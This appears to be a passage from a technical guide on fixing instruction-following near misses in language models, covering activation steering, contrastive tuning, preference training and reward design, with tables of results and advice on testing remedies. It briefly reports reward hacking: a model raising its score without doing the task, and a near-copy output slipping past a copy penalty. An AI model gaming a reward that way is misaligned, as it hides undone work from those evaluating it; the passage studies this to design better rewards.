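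Researchers can also add an instruction directly to the activations. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) computes a "steering vector" for each of 12 format instructions and 19 languages, and tests some of them without the instruction in the prompt. A vector averaged over many examples can capture "write in Urdu", but it works less well for an instruction to include a particular sentence, because that sentence changes with each prompt. A vector for "paraphrase" could have a similar problem, because the model would still have to work out what to do with each text.

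### Train on instructions that differ slightly

If a model overlooks small differences between instructions, one remedy is to train it on pairs of instructions that differ only slightly. Yang and colleagues did this with their instruction variants, which each change one part of an original. GPT-4 wrote the variants and the answers. In one version of the data, it answered each variant from scratch, and in the other, it revised its answer to the original instruction as little as possible.

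The researchers then built 6,445 training examples, each with an instruction, the right answer and the answer to a neighbouring instruction, labelled as the worse choice. They trained the models to imitate the right answer and combined this with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the worse one. As a control, they trained the same models on only the original instructions and answers. The table gives the share of instructions followed on a test of 680 unseen variants, as judged by GPT-4.

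| Model | Before training | Originals only | Variants, new answers | Variants, revised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.71 | 56.32 | 60.29 | 60.44 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 61.91 | 71.03 | 72.06 | 70.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.41 | 66.32 | 67.79 | 71.18 |
| Llama 2 13B | 58.82 | 62.56 | 64.41 | 65.15 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 73.53 | 72.06 | 79.26 | 81.62 |
| Orion 14B | 56.62 | 62.21 | 68.82 | 68.38 |

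With revised answers, the models gained about 8 points on average, about 4.5 more than the control. Without the control, all 8 points would seem to come from the variants. Even the 4.5 points may partly reflect the larger number of examples. Scores also rose on IFEval, which is scored by scripts instead of GPT-4, so the gain isn't just a better match to GPT-4's preferences. However, many of the changes were to constraints, like "polite" to "casual", so the study doesn't show how much the training would reduce near misses.

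Contrastive instruction tuning works on the model's internal representations. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, trained Alpaca to give similar representations to two wordings of one instruction with the same input, and different representations to items with different inputs and answers. For an item with representation h, a reworded version h⁺ and contrasting items h⁻, the added loss is:

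loss = −log [ exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / (exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(h, h⁻)/τ)) ]

Here, sim is cosine similarity and τ (0.05 in the study) controls how sharply the loss separates the items. The loss falls as h moves closer to h⁺ and further from every h⁻.

The paper reports an average gain of 2.5 points over ordinary training on the same data. Gains ranged from 1.5 points when the researchers paraphrased the instruction to 4.4 when they swapped individual words. Accuracy also varied less from one wording to another.

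This remedy suits a model that performs the operation under one wording and misses it under another. It wouldn't teach the model to tell "translate this question" from "answer this question", because the contrasting items have the same instruction and different inputs. Yan and colleagues chose them that way because the model already represented different tasks differently. To target near misses, a developer could instead contrast two instructions for the same input. The method also still needs a trial on rewriting, because all the test tasks were classification.

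*Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2023) earlier tested a related penalty for giving different outputs to different wordings of the same instruction, with consistent but modest gains. Choosing better training data alone may not be enough. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), training on selected subsets that improved general benchmark scores led to lower IFEval scores than training on the full data set.

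### Reward the rewriting itself

Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each output, not an example answer to imitate. But the model may learn to raise the score without doing the task, as Goldstein and colleagues' model did when it was rewarded only for meeting constraints.

Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, rewarded the operation directly. They trained IberianLLM, a 7-billion-parameter model, to simplify sentences, with this reward:

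reward = max(0, SARI/100 − copy penalty) × length factor

The copy penalty is 0.5 if the output is identical to the input and the reference isn't, and 0 otherwise. The length factor is 1 until the output is more than five words longer than the reference. After that it is exp(−4 × extra words / reference length).

The researchers added the length factor because the model often failed to stop writing, and the extra text frequently raised its SARI score by giving it more chances to match the reference. Almost half the outputs triggered the length penalty at the start of training, and 5% or fewer did by the end. The penalty starts abruptly. With a ten-word reference, a 15-word output keeps its full reward, but a 16-word output loses about 91% of it.

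The SARI calculation for the ferry sentence shows what a model would learn from this reward. The near-copy below is a new example, scored the same way.

| Output | SARI | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The ferry stopped running on Monday owing to mechanical failure (copy) | 24.4 | 0 |
| The ferry stopped running on Monday due to mechanical failure (near-copy) | 45.0 | 0.45 |
| The ferry stopped running on Monday owing to (truncation) | 50.4 | 0.50 |
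| The ferry broke down on Monday (simplification) | 64.2 | 0.64 |

The reward ranks the simplification first, but changing "owing" to "due" is enough to avoid the copy penalty. A penalty that grows with similarity to the input would prevent this, though it might also penalise light edits when a simple sentence needs nothing more.

The version of the model trained on English sentences did best. Its SARI score rose from 47.75 to 50.41 on a Catalan translation of the same data set, but the same sentence could appear in both the training and the test data with different references. On 304 separate Catalan sentences, its score rose from 43.31 to 44.50. Versions trained on Catalan and Spanish translations showed no significant change on those sentences. Each version had only one training run, and nobody rated the outputs for simplicity or meaning. The model stopped rambling, but a gain of about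 one point in SARI is weak evidence that it simplifies better.

### Test a remedy

Before trying a remedy, the evaluator should save the original outputs and their labels. Rerunning the same inputs then shows what changed, and the two groups need separate counts. Suppose a model had 20 near misses on 200 inputs and has 12 after the remedy:

| | Near miss after | No near miss after |
|---|---|---|
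| Near miss before | 6 | 14 |
| No near miss before | 6 | 174 |

The rate fell from 10% to 6%, but the remedy fixed 14 outputs and broke 6. If the remedy had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would happen about 12% of the time, so the test needs more inputs. Heo and colleagues report a figure similar to the bottom row, the share of successes that remain successes after the change. In this test, that share is 174 out of 180, or 97%.

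Some outputs would change on a second run even without the remedy, so the test needs a control that resembles the remedy but leaves out its active part. For a warning in the prompt, the control could be an unrelated sentence of the same length. For training, it is training on the same amount of ordinary data, and for a shift in activations, it is a shift in a random direction.

The next test uses wordings and operations that the developers didn't use to create the remedy. A model trained on "translate" and "paraphrase" should also get "summarise", "correct the spelling" and requests that name the operation less plainly ("I need this in French"). *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* includes a prompt that has a language model make such variants by replacing the task but keeping the constraints. A person or judge still has to check the new task. If the gain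 disappears on new operations, the model has learned a few commands rather than a general habit, though those commands may be all that a translation product needs.

The last check is for over-correction, and it needs test items for which the old behaviour is correct. A remedy that stops a model from answering questions may also stop it when the user wants an answer, just as Nguyen's models trained only on paraphrases reworded a question that called for "yes" or "no".

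| Problem the remedy targets | Request to add to the test | Sign of over-correction |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the input | "Copy this paragraph exactly" | Any changed word |
| Answers the question instead of translating it | "Answer this question in French" | A French version of the question |
| Paraphrases too lightly | "Paraphrase this lightly" | A heavy rewrite |
| Ignores a request to change the tone | "Make only the second sentence formal" | Formal wording in other sentences |

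For light edits, the evaluator can compare both the near-miss rate and how far outputs diverge from the source, before and after the remedy. A model that used to change 10% of the words and now changes 50% still produces paraphrases, so a judge that checks only whether the output is a paraphrase would miss the problem. For edits to one part of a text, a script can check that the rest is identical. *In-Place Instruction Following in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) has a scoring criterion for this, which lowers an output's score if the requested style spreads beyond the intended passage.

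The same check applies to a remedy that repairs outputs. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) prompts a model with its response and the instructions it broke, and has it rewrite the response with only the necessary changes. That works well for a missing heading. But when the response answers a question that the user wanted translated, almost nothing in it is worth keeping, and the model should start again from the input text.
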